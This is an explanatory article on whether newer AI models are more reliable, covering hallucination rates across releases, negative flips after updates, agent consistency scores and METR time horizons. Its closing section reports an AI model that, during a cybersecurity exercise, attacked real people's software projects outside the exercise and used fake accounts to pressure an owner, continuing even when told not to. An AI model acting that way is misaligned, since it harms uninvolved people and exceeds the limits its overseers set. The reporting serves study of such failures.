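Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, has models summarize documents and measures the share of summaries that contain something the document doesn't support. A model can do this correctly by sticking to the text, without knowing anything about the subject. In January 2025, Vectara reported a rate of 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.3% for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it. R1 did much worse on this test even though it was much better than V3 at mathematics.

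When Vectara switched its hallucination test to longer and harder documents in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller, older and cheaper Google model. Gemini 3 Pro led the AA-Omniscience index at the time. A company that chose it for summaries because of that ranking would have got about four times as many faulty summaries as with Flash-Lite.

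*HalluHard* (2026) tests longer conversations, with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge looks up those sources to check whether they support the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best but still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, the model's rate was about twice as high.

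Turning on web search therefore changed Opus 4.5's rate more than most new releases changed their developers' rates on AA-Omniscience. But the model's own reliability still matters when it can search, because it can find the right page and misread it, or cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't contain. An update could improve recall while making these mistakes more common, and none of the three recall tests would detect the increase.

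### Counting the rises and falls

The table below compares the hallucination rates of models with those of later models in the same line. The rates are percentages of all questions for PersonQA and SimpleQA, but only of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly for AA-Omniscience. The dates are those of the results, and two dates mean that the rates come from separate publications.

| Step | Test | Results from | Old rate | New rate | Change |
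|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 → o3 | PersonQA | Apr 2025 | 16% | 33% | Rise |
| o1 → o3 | SimpleQA | Apr 2025 | 44% | 51% | Rise |
| o3-mini → o4-mini | PersonQA | Jan and Apr 2025 | 15% | 48% | Rise |
| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | SimpleQA | Aug 2025 | 46% | 40% | Fall |
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | Aug 2025 | 75% | 26% | Fall |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | AA-Omniscience | Apr and Sep 2026 | about 86% | 92% | Rise |
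| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | Sep 2026 | 92% | 51% | Fall |
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.6 | AA-Omniscience | Nov 2025 and Apr 2026 | 48% | 61% | Rise |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | AA-Omniscience | Apr 2026 | 61% | 36% | Fall |
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience | Apr and summer 2026 | 36% | 50% | Rise |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | Sep 2026 | 64% | 73% | Rise |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience | Nov 2025 and Apr 2026 | 88% | 25–55% | Fall |
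| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience, then version 1.1 | Apr and Nov 2026 | 25–55% | 11% | Fall |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | AA-Omniscience | Nov 2025 and Apr 2026 | 64% | 22% | Fall |
| Grok 4.20 → Grok 4.20 v2 | AA-Omniscience | Apr 2026 | 22% | 17% | Fall |

The range for Gemini 3.1 Pro follows from its index of 33 and the fact that it was not among the three most accurate models or the three with the lowest hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' April results.

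Hallucination rates rose in 7 of the 15 rows and fell in 8. The step from o1 to o3 appears twice, so rates rose in 6 of the 14 distinct steps between models. But some of these steps skip a release (Opus 4.5 came between 4.1 and 4.6, for example), and others compare rates measured with different graders or questions. For seven steps, the same publication gives rates for a model and its direct successor. The rate rose in two of these (o1 to o3 and Fable 5 to Fable 5.1) and fell in five.

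Either count is enough to reject the claim that hallucination rates fall with every release, as is a single well-measured rise such as o3's doubled rate on PersonQA. But the falls tend to be larger than the rises, so the overall trend is still steeply downward.

Estimating how often a release raises the rate is much harder. Two of the seven best-measured steps were rises, which would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 71% if the seven were a random sample. They aren't. Artificial Analysis tends to mention hallucination rates in its launch reports when something notable has happened, so releases that barely changed the rate are probably missing. Developers also choose which tests to put in their system cards, and may favor those on which the new model does well.

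The choice of models can make the trend even more misleading. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience dropped from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April and 1% in September. But the 1% belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, according to Jackson and colleagues. This model isn't a successor to Grok 4.20 in any useful sense. It has only about a billion parameters, so it can't answer many of the questions correctly, and its rate is this low because it hardly ever gives a wrong answer.

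Hallucination rates also depend on a model's settings. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI rates come from models running at maximum effort, where they reason for longest before answering. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly better index at its "high" setting than at the more expensive "xhigh", so a customer who pays for less reasoning may see a different change from the one in the table. Fable 5's rate also partly reflects answers from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system sends some questions to that model instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

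Whether a release counts as an improvement can also depend on which kind of failure is measured. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell by 41 points, one of the largest falls in the table, but Artificial Analysis also found that it did worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. An office that uses the model to prepare documents might have considered the release a step backward.

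## Tasks that worked before and fail after an update

A new model can fail less often than the old one overall and still fail at many things the old one did well. Suppose accuracy on a test of 100 questions rises from 80% to 85%, but the new model gets 5% of the old model's right answers wrong. That is 5% of 80, or 4 questions lost. To finish 5 ahead, the new model must have gained 9 of the 20 questions that the old one got wrong. In general,

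new accuracy = old accuracy − losses + gains

so the two accuracies reveal only the difference between gains and losses. To count the losses, someone has to compare the two models' answers question by question.

### The negative flip rate

The losses are negative flips, and researchers divide them by two different totals:

- negative flips ÷ all questions
- negative flips ÷ questions the old model got right

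In the example, the first rate is 4% and the second is 5%. The first is the one used in the sum above. The second is the chance that something that used to work will break, which matters more to someone who has built a product on the old model. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old model's accuracy, so the two are far apart when the old model was weak. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 language models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The newer model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly, which is 29.3% of those questions but only 12.2% of the full set. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, so about 14.3% of all questions must have gone from wrong to right.

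*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all images that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong. The paper compared two copies of one network whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

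*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in language models. When a larger model replaced a smaller one at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the examples flipped from right to wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to 3 in 10 of a new model's errors were on examples the old model had got right.

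A flip rate is easier to judge when compared with the rate expected by chance. If the new model's errors in the first example were unrelated to the old model's, 12% of all questions (80% × 15%) would flip from right to wrong. The actual rate, 4%, is a third of that. Yan and colleagues call this fraction the relative negative flip rate. It was similar, about 30%, when they trained a smaller network twice. Successive models therefore tend to get the same questions right, but not nearly often enough to prevent flips.

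### Flip rates in recent updates

Sheng and Lu used six tests to compare small models with published weights before and after updates. The table shows the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong. It leaves out a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they treat separately because the new model was so much stronger.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
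|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K (simpler math) | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH (harder math) | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the newer model failed some tasks that the older one had solved. In the worst case, Mistral's newer model failed 248 of the 449 harder math problems that its predecessor had solved, although its accuracy on the test rose by 1.8 points.

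Lucky guesses inflate some of these rates. GPQA questions have four options, and these models scored little better than chance. If two models guessed at random, the second would miss 75% of the questions the first got right, even though no ability had been lost. The HumanEval rates are also rough, because each comes from only 10 to 17 flips.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the prompt the same and changed the model. Each model rated how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and a rating counted as right if it matched a human's. With a prompt called UMBRELA, 21.8% of ratings went from wrong to right between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 6.7% went from right to wrong. Llama 3 got only about 23% of the ratings right, so Llama 3.1 got about 29% of those wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the 6.7% as a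 share of the previously correct ratings, but it fits their other results only as a share of all ratings, which gives a net gain of 15.1 points, in line with the rises of 13 and 17 points on the two collections they used.

Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini did much more damage. With UMBRELA, 28.0% of all ratings went from right to wrong, nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. But with the EXAM prompt, which has the model check the passage against a list of questions, only 11.5% went from right to wrong and accuracy rose. A company could therefore have found GPT-5 Mini better or much worse than GPT-4o Mini, depending on the prompt it already used. Smaller updates tended to be safer. For example, only 2.3% of UMBRELA ratings went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

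A newer model can also do worse than an older one in the same family. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to complete another as that person. They then checked whether answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way among the simulated people as among real ones. They compared three Llama releases on only 14 pairs of questionnaires.

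| Release | Agreement with human correlations (1 is perfect) | Pairs with the right direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 13 of 14 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.696 | 13 of 14 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.649 | 10 of 14 | 0.403 |

None of the three measures improved with every release, and the newest release was the worst on all of them. Llama 3.3 must have got the direction wrong for at least three pairs that Llama 3.1 got right. Lee and Wang call the ranking "indicative only" because there are just 14 pairs. The choice of pairs also matters, since a Qwen model got the direction right for 83% of a set of 139 pairs but only 71% of these 14.

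### Real flips and chance flips

Some questions would flip even if the developer changed nothing, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is

p(1 − p)

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent run, the chance of a negative flip (a correct answer followed by a wrong one) is p(1 − p). This is 9% for p = 0.9 and 25% for p = 0.5. If a model always gives the same answers to 70 out of 100 questions and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 30 correctly, running it twice will produce 7.5 apparent negative flips on average.

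A single run can also miss a real decline. If the chance of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, one answer from each model will show a negative flip only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time.

Randomness in training, by contrast, can cause real flips. The two copies of Yan and colleagues' network differed only by chance, but each kept making the same errors after training ended. A user who switched from one copy to the other would have found the same images newly misclassified every time.

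To separate real changes from chance, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient has improved. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and calculated, for each question,

(new share right − old share right) ÷ standard error of the difference

A change in the share of right answers counts as reliable if dividing it by the standard error gives a result above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama 3 and 3.1, the standard error was 0.085. A fall from 9 right answers out of 10 to 6 gives −0.3 ÷ 0.085 = −3.5, which is reliable, while a fall from 9 to 8 gives −1.2, which isn't.

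Cacioli compared these results with an ordinary test in which each Llama model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word. The ordinary test showed a change on 329 questions, but for 83 of them (25%) the change was not reliable. It also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). Sheng and Lu's flip rates come from single answers of this kind, so they probably include some false alarms and leave out some real declines.

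Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. When Cacioli randomly swapped the two versions' labels, the number of declines could reach 299, so 254 is not unusually high by this check. The individual declines can still be real, because the median change among questions that changed reliably in either direction was 9 answers out of 10, far more than random word choice would normally cause.

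In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) applied repeated sampling to much stronger models than the small ones Cacioli tested. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, each one 50 times. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and moved the chance of a right answer by at least 20 percentage points. The shares below are out of all questions.

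| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
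| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. Their results are the best evidence that updates to leading models break things that worked, even when average accuracy rises. The rates would be lower on routine work that both versions nearly always get right, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models sometimes fail.

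To measure how misleading a single run would have been, they also drew one answer per question at random for each model. They found 175 negative flips across all their comparisons, including the direct step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 87 of these were reliable declines, and 8 were on questions where the newer model had reliably improved. Of the 202 reliable declines, 115 did not show up in the single answers.

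A stable average doesn't solve this problem. Yu and colleagues ran their Gemini models three times and accuracy hardly changed, but chance gains and losses on individual ratings could have canceled each other out.

### Sending requests back to the old model

If users could predict which requests would flip, they could keep the old model for those and use the new one for everything else. Sheng and Lu tested whether flips happen on the questions the old model found hardest. They ranked the old model's right answers by risk, treating low confidence as high risk, and calculated how often a randomly chosen flip ranked above a randomly chosen answer that survived. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval, so difficulty explains some of the flips, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

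No other signal worked on every type of task either. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple choice and simpler math. On harder math and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer helped more often. Combining several such comparisons rarely beat using the best one alone.

These signals also work less well in practice, because nobody knows in advance which of the old model's answers are right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence ranked flips correctly 82% to 85% of the time among questions the old model had got right. Among all questions, the figure was 59% to 63%, because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong.

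Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, using signals that compare the two versions. They discuss three cases:

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Random selection would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the signals helped find risky requests. But the old model also gave wrong answers to requests that the new one would have got right, and only the Gemma case shows a clear net gain. That gain is only about three programming problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. The approach also requires running both models and reading their internal probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide.

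Search systems face a similar trade-off. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an old keyword search method with newer ones that match meaning. The old method found a relevant passage for 1,600 of 3,452 questions. One of the new methods found one for 2,959, but failed on 63 that the old method had handled. Merging the two methods' results into one list of ten passages cut these losses to 12, but the merged list had relevant passages for 362 fewer questions overall than the new method alone. Keeping all the results from both methods avoided any losses, but could double the length of the list.

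### Lost ability or changed behavior?

A model can fail a test without having lost the ability the test is meant to measure, as a 2023 dispute over GPT-4 shows. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the March and June versions 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

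However, every number on the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without checking any of them. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suggested that the update had only changed GPT-4's default answer from "yes" to "no", and that the model may never have been good at recognizing primes.

Cacioli reports that a later version of the study gives a smaller fall, from 84% in March to 51% in June. If that test contained about as many composite numbers as primes, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. The June score would then fit Kapoor's explanation, but the March score would be too high for a model that always answered "yes".

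Changed behavior can still break a product. The June version also began adding descriptions to the code it wrote, which were accurate but could disrupt a program that expected only code. Xu and Wu found a more recent example in GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict grading. Under looser grading that ignored small differences in format, the gap was only 0.04 points. Software that needs an exact format would fail more often, even though a person reading the answers might not notice a decline. Users can sometimes fix these failures by rewriting the prompt or making their software accept small differences in format, but neither would help if the model had lost the underlying ability.

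### Training models to flip less

Developers could eliminate negative flips by releasing the old model again, so a low flip rate is only useful if the new model also improves. Yan and colleagues tried to get both with focal distillation, which adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output differs from the old one's. For each training example, the penalty is

(α + βc) × D

where D is the difference between the two outputs, and c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. A large β makes the new model imitate its predecessor mainly where the predecessor was right. This resembles the methods that limit forgetting, but it targets individual examples instead of average performance on old tasks.

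For a network retrained on the same images, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images. The new network's error rate was 30.47%, slightly higher than the 30.29% without focal distillation. Replacing each network with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, reduced flips further to 1.70% and lowered the error rate to about 26%. But the ensemble had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, so it takes much more computation to run.

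The better method depends on how much the model has changed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ensembles cut flips by 56% on average when the new language model was a retrained copy of the old one, and distillation cut them by 31%. When the new model was larger, ensembles cut flips by 21% and distillation by 36%. Ensembles mainly smooth out chance differences between training runs, so they help less when the two models differ for other reasons.

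*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one reduced flips as much as running all of them. The developer then has to run only one model, but still has to train them all. Another method, from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, uses the old model to choose among the new model's candidate answers, so the old model has to stay in service.

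Protecting old abilities can also make it harder to learn new ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) updated image classifiers to recognize more categories. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, their method cut flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and the error rate on the old categories from 28.4% to 24.7%. But the error rate over all categories barely changed, so the classifier must have become worse at the new ones. The method also requires training a second new model as a guide.

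Most of these results come from classifiers that choose among fixed labels, and there is less evidence for models that write long answers. Cacioli cites one method for language models, MUSCLE, which reduces negative flips by up to 40% by training a small add-on to make the new version more compatible with the old one.

Teaching a model to abstain can also cause negative flips if it starts withholding answers it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option to abstain. The method sets the threshold for abstaining by measuring how many correct answers the model would lose on images kept out of training. A stricter limit on those losses also reduces how often the model can abstain when it should.

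## Consistency, robustness and harmful errors in AI agents

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act on a wrong answer, for example by refunding the wrong amount or deleting a file. It may also fail today at a task it completed yesterday. An average success rate gives little information about such failures, so researchers have started to measure them separately.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton built agents on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only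 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. They asked each agent how confident it was after a task, and a language model checked the records for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve scores for four qualities:

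- consistency: whether the agent does the same thing each time
- robustness: whether it copes with rewording, faults and changed formats
- predictability: whether its confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does

### A score for consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

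and the researchers average this over all tasks. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures. With four successes, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. With three, it is only 0.2² = 0.04.

The two agents from the earlier example are both 80% accurate, but their consistency scores differ. The agent that always fails the same tasks scores 1, while the one that fails at random scores 0.36. If a customer gives the second agent the same task five times, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding on all five.

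An earlier draft of the paper used a faulty formula. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the project's results, explains the mistake. The researchers had estimated the variance of the five results in a way that gives 5/4 × p(1 − p), then divided it by p(1 − p). The ratio was therefore 1.25 whenever the results were mixed. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the formula replaced with zero, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. The corrected version divides p(1 − p) by 0.25, its largest possible value:

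1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

The new score is slightly too high because it is based on only five attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five attempts can't split evenly, so it will score 0.2 on average. The same effect shrinks the differences between agents by about a fifth.

High consistency isn't always good, either. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, mostly because it fails so consistently.

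### What improved and what didn't

The table gives the range of the tracker's scores across the 15 agents (1 is perfect) and the trend Rabanser and colleagues found in newer models.

| Measure | Lowest and highest score | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | Little improvement |
| Coping with tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | Modest improvement |
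| Calibration (confidence matches accuracy) | 0.36–0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination (more confidence in successes than in failures) | 0.54–0.75 | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67–0.99 | Clear improvement |

When agents repeated a task, they usually chose similar kinds of actions but performed them in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its choice of method varies more.

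Oddly, agents handle a crashed tool better than a reworded request. For someone who has built a product on an agent, the trouble with rewording matters more, since customers rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker completes 80.0% of its tasks, but its discrimination score is only 0.54.

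Some of the improvement in calibration may also be a side effect of higher accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence and completes 40% of its tasks, its confidence is 60 points too high. If its successor also always reports 100% but completes 80%, the gap shrinks to 20 points, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Discrimination doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, which may be partly why it has lagged behind.

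Safety improved on τ-bench, where the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good behavior on most tasks can't cancel out a rare disaster.

That overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases and hardly at all on GAIA. The models released in 2026, which the researchers added later, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, the nearest earlier models from the same developers in the sample. Each of these comparisons spans more than one release. If anything, that makes the result stronger evidence against steady improvement, because the agents had more than one chance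 to become more reliable.

### How much the scores can bear

Accuracy and reliability use different scales, so it is hard to say which has improved faster. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. In percentage points, the accuracy gap is more than three times the reliability gap. As a share of the improvement the lowest-ranked agent would need for a perfect score, the gaps are about 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less.

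The ranking also depends on how the tracker weights each dimension, and someone who cared only about consistency would choose the agent it ranks second. More than three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, and almost none comes from robustness, where even the weaker agent scores 0.92.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover a small part of what agents do. With 26 tasks, one task going from five successes to three lowers an agent's average consistency by nearly 0.04. Each test used only one scaffold, and a different one could change the results. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

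Faults in the tests can look like faults in the agents. On τ-bench, an agent that confidently solved a task whose answer key was wrong appeared overconfident, and predictability rose for almost every agent once the researchers removed those tasks. On GAIA, some agents could find the answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the test. A missing piece of software also made agents fail every spreadsheet task, so their results on those tasks were perfectly consistent for a reason unrelated to the model. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

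### Success on longer tasks

The best evidence for optimism comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

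Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time. This amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, at the point where (t/h)ᵏ is 1/4.

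tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's results for two of OpenAI's models, from which k follows.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 |

Both horizons rose, as expected if reliability improves with capability. If k stays at about 0.9, each doubling of the horizon nearly halves the odds of failure on a task of fixed length. With three doublings a year, a task that agents now fail 20% of the time would have a failure rate of about 4% a year later.

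But the 80% horizon rose by only 25%, compared with 49% for the 50% horizon, so k fell. If the curves are extended to 99% success, both models have a horizon of about half a minute. That is too long an extrapolation to rank the models by, but it shows that the headline figure is a poor guide to performance on tasks that must almost never fail. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum discussion from early 2026, the two horizons had moved together before they started to diverge. One suggested explanation was that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

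Noise was a reasonable suspicion. In January, METR (2026) said that its test had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and when a model passes nearly every task, there is little data to show where it starts to fail.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do less well when a task calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, but specifically on tasks where a computer can check the result.

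Ordinary office work is often not verifiable in this sense. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

METR's time horizons don't show whether each release improves on the last. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases, so it could miss a decline. The horizons also can't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same 25-minute tasks from one that fails at random, because both can have the same 80% horizon.

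### Is reliability redundant?

METR's results support an objection that Rabanser and colleagues themselves discuss, which is that separate reliability scores measure a temporary problem. If models keep becoming more capable, the argument goes, they will eventually complete every task. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence.

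Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect and will probably remain so as researchers design harder tests. The consistency formula can be used to check how close to perfect an agent must be for the argument to hold. At a given accuracy a, consistency is lowest, at (2a − 1)², when the agent has the same chance of success at every task.

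| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

Readers can infer very little about an agent's consistency from an accuracy of 80%, but nearly everything from an accuracy of 99%. The objection is therefore strong for easy tasks that agents almost always complete, but weak for GAIA.

Even 99% accuracy may not be enough for agents working alone on high-stakes tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a post about the draft, that such agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. At 100 tasks a day, an agent would fail once every 10 days at the low end of that range and once every 1,000 days at the high end. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

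They also list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of scores is partly subjective, and reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

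Reliability could still improve quickly under that expectation. METR's curve also makes each tenfold cut in the odds of failure equally hard, and with k at 0.9 and a doubling every four months, each cut would take about 15 months. A task that agents complete 80% of the time today would reach 99.9% in about three years and 99.999% in about five and a half. The weakest assumption is that k stays at 0.9. If it keeps falling, as it did from o3 to GPT-5, the last few failures will take much longer to remove, which would justify the Princeton researchers' decision to measure them separately.

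### Harmful actions from release to release

The rules in τ-bench concern refunds and identity checks. An agent with wider powers can do worse things, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

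In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI replayed the incident in October with simulated tools. The researchers added up to 16 clues that the owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clues. When they also inserted a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped and asked, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared showed some gap of this kind between their answers and their actions. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

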